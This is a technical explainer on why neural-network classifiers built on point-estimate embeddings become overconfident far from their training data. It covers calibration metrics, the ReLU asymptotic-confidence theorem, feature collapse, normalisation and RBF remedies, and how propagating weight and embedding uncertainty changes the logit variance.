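# Why classifiers on point-estimate representations are overconfident far from their training data, and what propagating representation uncertainty changes

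## Embeddings, confidence and what it means to be far from the data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and most of them give a probability for every class. People and other programs use that probability to decide whether to act on the answer or check it. The probability is often fairly reliable for inputs that resemble the training examples, but it can still be close to 1 for inputs that resemble nothing in training. One family of remedies tracks the uncertainty in the network's internal quantities and averages the prediction over it.

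### From an input to a probability

Take a classifier that sorts images of handwritten digits into ones and sevens. It has two parts. The encoder, which contains nearly all of the network, turns the image into a list of numbers called the embedding (or representation). The head, often a single linear layer, turns the embedding into scores for the classes. Real embeddings are long: an image network that van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, use as an encoder outputs 640 numbers. Two are enough here. Suppose the encoder maps a cleanly written seven to z = (2, 0), and suppose training has left the head with weights w = (2, 0). The head multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up:

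logit = w · z = (2 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 4

A logit can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), maps it to a probability, here σ(4) = 0.982 for "seven", which leaves 0.018 for "one". With K classes, the head produces K logits f₁, …, f_K, and the softmax function replaces the sigmoid, giving pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Confidence is the highest of these probabilities, which is always at least 1/K and is 0.982 for this seven.

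Because both functions use the exponential, a small increase in a logit can change the probabilities substantially, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Doubling the embedding to (4, 0) raises the confidence from 0.982 to 0.9997. The logit depends on which side of the decision boundary the embedding lies and how far it is from that boundary. Confidence therefore depends on distance from the boundary, not on distance from the training data, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. For ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence even approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence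 predictions far away from the training data*.

The prediction does not account for uncertainty in the embedding or the weights. The embedding (2, 0) is a point estimate, a single best value with no measure of its reliability. A sharp scan and a smudged photocopy may both end up at (2, 0), and the head then treats them identically. The weights (2, 0) are also point estimates, and the same values could have come from ten training images or ten thousand.

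### Uncertainty in the label, the embedding and the weights

Some people write a one with such a long upstroke that half of all readers would take it for a seven. A better scan would not help, because the written digit itself is ambiguous. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a cluttered desk, for which "desk", "monitor" and "coffee mug" are all defensible classes. In both cases the uncertainty is in the label. A point-estimate classifier can represent this uncertainty by placing the embedding near the decision boundary, where the logit is close to 0 and the probability is close to one half.

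A blurred photograph of a face shows one person with one right name, but it doesn't fully determine the embedding. It shows the hair colour, barely shows the eye colour and shows nothing usable of the ears. Representing the face as a single vector therefore means guessing the missing details. A distributional embedding instead gives a probability distribution over vectors, and the spread of that distribution is the embedding uncertainty. A sharper photograph of the same face would reduce it. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) lists blurred, partly hidden and ambiguous inputs as the cases this spread is meant for.

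Weight uncertainty does not depend on the quality of the input. Suppose every training image of a one or a seven has an embedding whose second coordinate is 0. The head's second weight is then multiplied by zero in every training example, so the labels carry no information about it. Its final value of 0 is an artifact of the training procedure, and more images of the same kind would not help determine it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal version of this situation. All training inputs sit at x = 0, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label at x = 1 equals a hidden bit. A single example at x = 1 reveals the bit completely, but even a million examples at x = 0 give no information about it.

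These are three of the five sources of uncertainty that Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) list in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, where they are called class assignment, new input data and model parameters. The other two are errors in the training data and the choice of model. Much of the literature prefers to divide uncertainty into aleatoric (randomness in the data) and epistemic (lack of knowledge). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces readers to this distinction. Embedding uncertainty does not fit neatly into either category. Mucsányi and colleagues classify it as aleatoric, which is supposed to be irreducible, although a second photograph would often remove it.

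Researchers also disagree about what these terms mean. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) tabulates seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. In its simplest example, a learner has narrowed the probability of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Specifying whether the uncertainty is in the label, the embedding or the weights avoids this disagreement and determines which average to compute.

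### Averaging over a posterior

A Gaussian, or bell curve, is the usual way to represent uncertainty about a number. It has only two parameters, a mean, which sets its centre, and a variance, which sets its width. For a list of numbers, the mean becomes a vector and the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

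For weights, the distribution comes from Bayes' rule. The prior is a broad distribution over all weight settings that seem possible before any data. Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probability of each setting according to how well it predicts the training labels, then rescales the result to sum to 1. This gives the posterior, which is narrow for weights that the data determine closely and as wide as the prior for weights the data carry no information about. The final prediction averages the probabilities predicted under all plausible settings, with more plausible settings counting more.

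In the digit example, the data fix the first weight at about 2 but don't determine the second. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the posterior gives equal probability to −1, 0 and 1 for the second weight. We consider three inputs whose embeddings differ only in the second coordinate.

| Embedding | Logits for second weight −1, 0, 1 | Confidence with the point estimate w = (2, 0) | Confidence after averaging |
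|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4, 4, 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| (2, 4) | 0, 4, 8 | 0.982 | 0.827 |
| (2, 8) | −4, 4, 12 | 0.982 | 0.667 |

The mean logit is 4 in every row, and the predicted class is always "seven". Confidence falls because the sigmoid is nearly flat at the top, so raising the logit from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02 to the probability, while lowering it from 4 to 0 subtracts 0.48. Disagreement among the weight settings doesn't reduce confidence at (2, 0), where there are training data, and it grows along the direction in which there are none.

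Averaging over the embedding works the same way. If the weights are fixed at (2, 0) and a smudged seven has a first coordinate of 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, the logits are again 0, 4 and 8, and the confidence is again 0.827. The same confidence can therefore come from a gap in the training data or from a bad photocopy. Averaging does harm when the spread is the wrong size. For example, if the encoder assigned this spread to a perfectly legible seven, averaging would make the classifier underconfident.

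### Two meanings of "far"

An input's distance from the training data can differ greatly depending on whether one measures it before or after the encoder.

Distance in input space compares the raw inputs, for images pixel by pixel. The encoder cannot distort this distance, but for images it means rather little, since sliding a seven a few pixels can change more pixels than turning it into a one. Similarly, changing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence, while changing ten may preserve it. Liu and colleagues therefore define distance through a metric suited to the data, such as similarity of meaning for sentences, but somebody has to supply that metric.

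The head receives only the embedding, so only distance in embedding space can affect its output. Whether that distance is informative depends on the encoder. Training pushes the encoder to separate the known classes, and it may discard any difference that doesn't help, including the difference between a seven and a picture of a garden hoe. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clusters of points in a plane and a marked point far from both. An unconstrained encoder maps the whole plane onto a line, and the marked point lands on top of one of the clusters. After this feature collapse, the head treats an input that was far from the data as an ordinary member of a class.

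A common countermeasure constrains the encoder h so that it roughly preserves distances:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps distinct inputs from getting the same embedding, and the upper bound keeps a trivial change in the input from moving its embedding far. Preserving distances exactly is usually impossible because the embedding has fewer dimensions than the input. It is probably also undesirable, because too strict a bound pushes the network towards copying its input, as Liu and colleagues note.

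Feature collapse limits how much averaging over the head's weights can reduce overconfidence. If the encoder maps the garden hoe to (2, 0), all three weight settings in the table give a logit of 4, and the averaged confidence is 0.982, the same as for a real seven. Only the embedding's spread could still lower that confidence, and only if the encoder happens to output a wide spread for hoes.

### Calibration where there may be no right answer

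A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Calibration is defined over a population of inputs, not for a single prediction, and a classifier can be calibrated on one population and badly miscalibrated on another. Assessing calibration far from the training data therefore requires a population of faraway inputs with correct labels.

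An input far from the training data sometimes still has a correct label. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) separates two kinds of test. In the first, the tester rotates, blurs or otherwise degrades familiar inputs. A rotated seven is still a seven, so the tester can measure accuracy and check whether confidence falls with it, as it ought to. In the second, the inputs come from a different dataset and belong to none of the classes. If the classes are "one" and "seven" and the input is the letter Q, every prediction is wrong, so the tester has no correct labels to compare with and can examine only the predictions.

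Hein and colleagues regard low confidence on such inputs as a minimal requirement for any classifier. A less strict requirement is that some score, whatever its absolute level, separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so that a threshold can filter out the unfamiliar ones.

Liu and colleagues treat the question of how confident a classifier should be outside its training domain as a game against nature. The classifier chooses its probabilities, and nature then chooses the label distribution that gives the largest expected penalty. Outside the training domain, this can be any distribution. Under a broad family of penalties, the classifier's best strategy there is to give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. For example, suppose there are two classes and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A prediction of 0.5 has a penalty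 of 0.69 whichever class is correct, while a prediction of 0.982 has a penalty of 0.02 if it is right and 4.02 if it is wrong.

That reasoning is deliberately pessimistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It is reasonable for a classifier trained on trucks to favour "truck" the first time it is given a pickup. The reasoning also assumes that the faraway input belongs to one of the K classes, so for the letter Q, low confidence is more of a convention for signalling "none of these". The two ideals can also conflict, because if a classifier still labels 95% of mildly rotated sevens correctly, a confidence of one half on them is cautious but badly calibrated.

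### Measuring confidence, and what each measure misses

Mean maximum confidence, the simplest measure, is the classifier's confidence averaged over a test set. It needs no labels, and it should be near 1/K on inputs without a correct class. But an average can hide extreme values. With two classes, ninety inputs at 0.55 and ten at 0.99 average 0.59, which hides the ten overconfident predictions. A classifier with confidence 1/K on every input gets a perfect value, so the measure means little unless it is also reported for familiar inputs.

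AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The score can be the confidence or any other quantity, and AUROC does not require a threshold. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure how high they are. If every familiar input has a confidence of 0.9999 and every unfamiliar one 0.99, the AUROC is 1, although anyone reading the confidences would trust them all.

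Hendrycks and Gimpel add that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a threshold catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would then be unfamiliar.

Expected calibration error needs labels. One sorts the n test predictions into M bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin Bₘ:

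ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The result is easy to interpret as the typical gap between how often the classifier is right and how often its confidence implies it should be. However, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can score a perfect zero by ignoring its input and always outputting the overall class frequencies. Overconfidence on some inputs can also cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin. The estimate depends on the number of bins and tends to be too high, which *V-ECE* (2026) tries to correct.

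Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, is harder to cheat. It is the average of −log p(correct class) over the test set, the same penalty as in the game above. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best average value. The classifier that outputs one half for every digit has a cross-entropy of 0.69 per input, while one that can tell ones from sevens has a much lower cross-entropy.

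Cross-entropy mixes accuracy with calibration, so an improvement may come from either. Its lowest attainable value depends on how ambiguous the inputs are, which is usually unknown. It also penalizes rare, confident errors heavily. A classifier that assigns the correct class a probability of one in a billion incurs a loss of 20.7, about as much as it would on thirty inputs where it assigned the correct class a probability of one half. This severity is useful on shifted inputs, where confident errors are the main worry. Cross-entropy is undefined on inputs with no correct class.

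## Proofs that a point-estimate classifier becomes confident far from its data

The digit classifier's head has weights (2, 0), so its decision boundary is the line where the first coordinate of the embedding is zero. An embedding on the sevens' side of that line, at distance r from it, has a logit of 2r. Suppose the training images of sevens all lie near r = 2 and those of ones lie equally far on the other side. The head's confidence is then 0.88 at r = 1, 0.998 at r = 3 and 0.999999998 at r = 10, although no training image lies near r = 10. The labels determined how steeply the logit should rise between the two clusters, and because the logit is linear, it keeps rising at the same rate beyond them.

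The encoder before the linear head could in principle keep every embedding close to the clusters, but Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks generally don't do this. Once an input is far enough from the training data, the whole network, from raw input to logits, behaves like the linear head.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling. It also covers leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative results instead of setting them to zero. The proof has four steps.

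**The network is affine in pieces.** An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Fix which hidden units are on and which are off. The units that are off output zero and the units that are on pass their sums through unchanged, so the network reduces to a chain of affine functions, which is itself affine. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern satisfy one linear inequality per hidden unit. They therefore form a convex region with flat sides, a linear region, and there are only finitely many of them because there are only finitely many patterns. On region number l, the K logits are

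f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ

where Vˡ is a matrix with one row per class and aˡ is a list of constants.

**A ray ends in one region.** For any input x, the point αx moves away from the origin in a straight line as α grows. Once the point leaves a convex region it can't return, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. There are finitely many regions, so the point changes region only finitely many times, and beyond some value of α it stays in one region.

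**The gaps between logits grow without limit.** In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the class's row of the matrix. Let k\* be the class with the largest vₖ · x. Its lead over another class j is

α(vₖ\* − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ\* − aⱼ)

The factor that multiplies α is positive and the rest is constant, so the lead increases forever.

**Confidence approaches 1.** Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e to the power of the winning logit gives

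pₖ\* = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead over j))

with the sum running over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability of class k\* tends to 1. With ten classes, a lead of 9.1 over each of the other nine is already enough for a confidence of 0.999.

The proof also works for a line that starts at a training image instead of the origin. Such a line eventually stays in one region, and the same calculation applies to its direction.

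### What the theorem requires

The result holds for every x except those for which two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x. In the digit example, an embedding that moves straight along the decision boundary keeps a logit of 0 and a confidence of one half, however far it goes. Such directions make up a set of measure zero, so a direction chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them.

The second condition is that no Vˡ has two identical rows. If two rows are identical, the difference between those two logits is constant throughout the region. For example, a network with a single input x and the logit 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(−x − 1) has both units off between −1 and 1, so the logit there is 0 and the confidence is one half. The conclusion still holds for this network because every ray leaves that interval. At x = 4 the logit is 6 and the confidence is 0.998, and at x = −4 the logit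 is −9 and the confidence in the other class is 0.9999. The conclusion would fail only for a network with flat regions that extend to infinity. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine ordinary training producing such regions everywhere, and they leave open how to enforce them.

The theorem's most important condition in practice is that inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values have a fixed limit, though sensor readings and financial quantities may not. The theorem also doesn't specify how far away confidence becomes excessive, because that depends on the slopes in the last region and on where that region begins. For images, then, it proves that the function the network computes has a defect, but not that the defect shows up on any actual photograph.

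Temperature scaling, the most common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T, which the developer fits on held-out examples. This leaves the limit unchanged, because the winning class's lead, now α(vₖ\* − vⱼ) · x / T plus a constant, still grows without bound as α increases. With T = 4, the linear head's confidence at r = 10 falls from practically 1 to 0.993, but at r = 40 the scaled logit is again 20 and confidence is again practically 1. Scaling also lowers confidence for the familiar sevens at r = 2, from 0.982 to 0.731. A rule that declines to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence far from the training data is high.

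Changing the training data has a similar limitation. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images, including noise that an optimiser had altered to raise the networks' confidence. The theorem still applies because these are ReLU networks, and in most cases scaling the noise far enough made them confident again.

### Inputs that cannot move arbitrarily far

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that the usual pictures of this problem mislead people about images, text and audio. In a two-dimensional plot, the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point, and that is the case the theorem describes. An unfamiliar photograph is different. It mostly lacks the features that the encoder's filters detect, so its embedding tends to be shorter than a familiar one. The effect on the head is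 clear if one writes the logit in terms of lengths and an angle:

w · z = ‖w‖ ‖z‖ cos θ

A shorter embedding z shrinks all logits by the same factor, as a higher temperature would. An unusual combination of features also tends to reduce the cosine between z and the weight vector of the best-matching class, which lowers confidence further in a well-arranged head.

To test the idea on more than a handful of datasets, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all contained digit-like strokes. So a deep network's confidence carries some information about how familiar an input is, at least within the range of valid inputs.

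In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight image and text datasets that the more easily a small classifier could tell test inputs from training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training set. In the later layers, the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs lay increasingly outside the directions that the weight matrices amplify, and they shrank from layer to layer until the networks' constant terms dominated the output.

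This is evidence against the belief that networks are confident about everything strange, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns inputs whose length grows without bound, whereas Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or switched from photographs to sketches, and their mathematical analysis restricts inputs to a length of at most 1. The drift towards a constant is also only a tendency, and the exceptions they report include adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network. The constant answer can also be confident. If 95% of the training digits were sevens, it would give "seven" a probability of 0.95.

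Confidence can also fall on unfamiliar inputs but remain far above the ideal. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its mean maximum confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers outside those classes. The ideal value on SVHN is 0.1. Extrapolation along a ray can't fully explain the SVHN figure, because the house numbers have the same pixel range as the training images.

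### Feature collapse

The other mechanism is feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input gets the same embedding as a familiar one. If a garden hoe has the same embedding as the digit seven, no score computed from the embedding alone can separate them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) applies this argument to probability densities, since inputs with the same embedding have the same distances to the class centres and the same density. For this reason, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes detecting unfamiliar inputs from high-level embeddings as impossible once collapse has occurred. Inputs with nearly the same embedding are almost as hard to separate, because a smooth head gives them almost the same output.

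Collapse and extrapolation are nearly opposite failures. In extrapolation, an unfamiliar input gets an unusually long embedding, which makes a linear head more confident in a class, whereas in collapse it gets an ordinary embedding that even a perfect head could not distinguish from a familiar input's. The theorem's flat exceptions include an extreme form of collapse, in which the encoder gives every input in an outer region the same embedding. All rows of V are then zero in that region, and the confidence stays at its value for that embedding. Where the theorem applies, the logit gaps grow without bound, which is possible with finite weights only if the embedding also grows without bound. Collapse is therefore mainly a problem at moderate distances, where realistic unfamiliar inputs are.

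Training encourages collapse because it rewards only separating the known classes, even if the encoder does so through a shortcut that happens to work in the training set. In a related phenomenon, neural collapse, the embeddings within each class tend to converge on a single point. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two are connected because an encoder that maps all sevens to nearly one point has become insensitive to many differences between inputs, including some that may distinguish a seven from a hoe.

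Experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues show that changing the classifier's head doesn't solve the problem by itself. They replaced the linear head with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose uncertainty, with a distance-based kernel, returns to its prior level away from the data. With an unconstrained encoder trained on CIFAR-10, one version of this model separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498, which is chance, and a second version reached 0.876. With an encoder constrained to roughly preserve distances, the two versions reached 0.959 and 0.958. The unconstrained encoders also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the entire difference, but the models' accuracies on CIFAR-10 differed by only about two points.

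In this model, the training objective contributes to the collapse. Once the fit to the labels can't improve further, training can lower the objective only by reducing its complexity penalty, the log determinant of the kernel matrix. The determinant shrinks as embeddings become more alike, so the encoder can keep lowering the penalty by pushing them together.

Researchers have tried several ways to stop an encoder from discarding too much information. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the term feature collapse, penalises the model during training when small changes in the input change its output too little or too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and limit how much each layer can stretch distances. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic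 Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared this approach with a training term that rewards an encoder for keeping enough information to reconstruct the input. Van Amersfoort's approach reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The reconstruction term did not prevent collapse, and features that didn't help separate the classes could still vanish completely.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each mechanism matters on ordinary image benchmarks. They trained a standard network on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They then compared a softmax-based score with a density fitted to the training embeddings, which should be low for any embedding away from the clusters. They attributed the density's advantage over the softmax score to extrapolation, and its remaining gap from a perfect AUROC to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar embeddings.

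| Training set | AUROC points lost to extrapolation | AUROC points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap causes a larger loss than extrapolation on average, but extrapolation causes the larger loss on the two simple greyscale datasets. The split is approximate, since any weakness in the fitted density counts as overlap, and the extrapolation column includes familiar images that deserve low confidence because their classes are hard to tell apart. Still, overlap causes so much more of the loss on the harder datasets that fixing only the head would leave most of it in place.

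### Normalised embeddings

Many current networks use layer normalisation, which removes one of the theorem's conditions. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so the result has bounded length however large the input was. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that everything computed after such a layer also stays bounded, including the logits, so confidence can't approach 1 in the limit. Batch normalisation keeps the logits bounded on the training set, but a test input far from that set can still produce enormous ones.

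*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives a stronger result in the same direction, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss. For fully connected ReLU networks without layer normalisation, there is always some training set for which the output, averaged over random starting weights, grows without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps that average below a bound that depends on the training set but not on the test input. In small experiments with finite networks, those without layer normalisation continued their trend at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off.

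The guarantee depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that the outputs of a network with layer normalisation can again be arbitrarily large if every weight setting that minimises the training loss is allowed, including those that gradient descent would not reach. Their main theorems also concern numerical predictions, and bounding an output does not establish that probabilities are calibrated.

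Even a firm bound on the logit doesn't tie confidence to distance. Suppose the digit classifier rescales every embedding to length 2 before applying the weights (2, 0). The logit becomes 4 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embedding and the first axis, so confidence can never exceed 0.982. But rescaling makes (2, 0) and (200, 0) identical, so both have a confidence of 0.982. Embeddings at (0, 2) and (0, 200) both have a confidence of one half, because confidence now depends only on direction. The cap may also be too high to be useful. If the classifier rescales embeddings to length 10 instead, the largest logit is 20 and the largest confidence is again 0.999999998. Normalisation also discards length, which is one of the two signals that Pearce and colleagues found to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images.

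### Point estimates that avoid the limit

If point estimation alone caused the overconfidence, every classifier with fixed weights would have it. Radial basis function (RBF) networks are a counterexample. Their logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training inputs:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here xₗ is a training input, γ sets how quickly the bumps fade, and the weights αₖₗ are ordinary point estimates. Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as the distance r from x to the nearest training input satisfies

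r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. The proof takes only a few lines. Each bump is at most exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most A·exp(−γr²). The condition makes this no larger than log(1 + Kε), and nearly equal logits give nearly equal probabilities. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 20 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.63. Beyond it the confidence can't exceed 0.51.

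This classifier has no probability distribution over its weights or representations. Its confidence falls far from the training data because its logits shrink with distance, whereas a ReLU network's logits grow. However, it relies on distance between raw inputs, which means little for images. Applying the radial basis functions (RBFs) to embeddings makes the distance more meaningful but allows feature collapse again, which is why the 2020 paper that named feature collapse combines an RBF-type output with a sensitivity penalty. Hein and colleagues called a comparable guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

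In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) constructed a classifier whose predictions provably approach uniform far from the training data. They kept an ordinary ReLU classifier and added two Gaussian mixture densities over the inputs, one fitted to the training data and the other to a broad collection of other images. The prediction is an average of the ReLU network's probabilities, weighted in proportion to the training density, and the uniform distribution, weighted in proportion to the other density. If the Gaussians for the other images are all wider than those for the training data, the training density vanishes faster with distance. The ReLU network's weight then tends to zero, so the predicted probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K however confident the network is.

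Rashid and colleagues avoid modelling densities altogether. They add an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others and give it the logit

z_extra = w · G(x)² + b

where G(x) is the embedding, the square applies to each coordinate separately, and all the weights in w are positive. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the embedding's length, but this one grows with its square. It must therefore overtake them eventually. Rashid and colleagues proved that no original class can reach a limiting probability of 1, whatever the network, and that for ReLU networks the extra class wins far away in almost every direction. An ordinary "none of these" class has no such guarantee. Its logit is linear like the others, so the theorem for ReLU networks applies to it as one more class, and the steepest slope wins.

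A classifier can stay confident over a long distance before the extra class eventually takes over. Suppose the logits at distance r are r for "seven", −r for "one" and 0.1r² − 3 for the extra class. The probability of "seven" is 0.972 at r = 2, rises to 0.996 at r = 5 and is still 0.953 at r = 10. The extra class overtakes "seven" only at r = 12.4, and by r = 20 the probability of "seven" is practically zero. The crossing point depends on training, for which the method uses 300,000 auxiliary images as examples of unfamiliar inputs for the extra class.

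Those auxiliary images probably account for most of the method's ability to reject realistic unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar photographs tend to have shorter embeddings, and squaring a short embedding makes the extra logit smaller. Rashid and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, their method wrongly accepted 6.0% of unfamiliar ones, against 5.7% for an ordinary extra class trained on auxiliary images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 25.9% and 27.5%. The squared term made a clear difference only on inputs moved very far from the training data.

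### Architecture or missing uncertainty

Hein and colleagues concluded in 2019 that overconfidence far from the training data is "an inherent problem of the neural network architecture" and that only a change of architecture can resolve it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, restate the theorem but attribute the problem to fitting a single best value for each weight, writing that "this lack of uncertainty is the primary cause". They support this by proving that, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a two-class ReLU network, confidence far from the training data has a limit below 1, even if only the head's weights are uncertain.

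Kristiadi and colleagues prove that adding weight uncertainty to a ReLU network keeps its confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. An RBF network also provably avoids this limit, even with point estimates, because its function has a different shape. The overconfidence in the original theorem therefore requires both logits that grow with distance and a prediction that ignores uncertainty about how fast they grow. Calling the second factor "primary" overstates its role, since fixed weights don't cause this overconfidence when the function decays with distance. The 2019 conclusion that only a new architecture can help is also too strong if the aim is only to keep confidence away from 1.

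It is more defensible if the aim is Hein and colleagues' original one, nearly uniform probabilities wherever there are no data, since a limit below 1 may still be 0.95. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) returned to this gap in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They trace the remaining overconfidence to the network's finite number of ReLU units, and remove it by adding a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many. This remedy works through uncertainty, but the uncertainty comes from units that the original architecture doesn't have.

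## What the mathematics predicts when uncertainty is propagated

How fast the variance of the logit grows with distance from the data determines whether averaging over uncertainty only keeps confidence below 1 far away or brings it down to 1/K. That variance has a short formula, which also covers uncertainty in the embedding.

### The mean and variance of the logit

Let the head's weights w have mean m and covariance S, let the embedding z have mean u and covariance C, and assume that w and z are independent. With a single coordinate, the logit is a product of two uncertain numbers. *A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) starts from the standard rule for such a product:

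Var(wz) = u² · Var(w) + m² · Var(z) + Var(w) · Var(z)

The version for vectors takes two steps. First hold the embedding fixed at z. Only the weights vary, so the logit has mean mᵀz and variance zᵀSz. Then let z vary as well. The total variance is the average of that variance plus the variance of that mean:

v = E[zᵀSz] + Var(mᵀz)

The average on the left equals uᵀSu + tr(SC), where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The variance on the right equals mᵀCm. Together:

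mean logit = mᵀu
v = uᵀSu + mᵀCm + tr(SC)

*Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning* (Angelini, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2023) gives the same formula with an extra term for the variance of the head's constant. The formula is exact and requires only independence and finite variances, not Gaussians.

The term uᵀSu is the contribution of weight uncertainty at the embedding's mean. It grows with the square of the mean embedding's length and is largest along directions where the training data constrain the weights least. The term mᵀCm is the contribution of embedding uncertainty at the mean weights. Only spread along the mean weight vector contributes to this term, because moving an embedding parallel to the decision boundary doesn't change its logit. The term tr(SC) is large where an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain coordinate, even if both have a mean of zero.

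In the digit example, m = (2, 0). Suppose the variance is 0.01 for the first weight, 1 for the second, which the data don't determine, and 0.25 for each coordinate of the embedding. For a seven at u = (2, 0), the three terms are 0.04, 1 and 0.25, so v is 1.29. Nearly all of the third term comes from the second coordinate, whose mean weight and mean value are both zero. For an unfamiliar input at (2, 8), uᵀSu rises to 64.04 while the other two terms stay the same, so v is 65.3.

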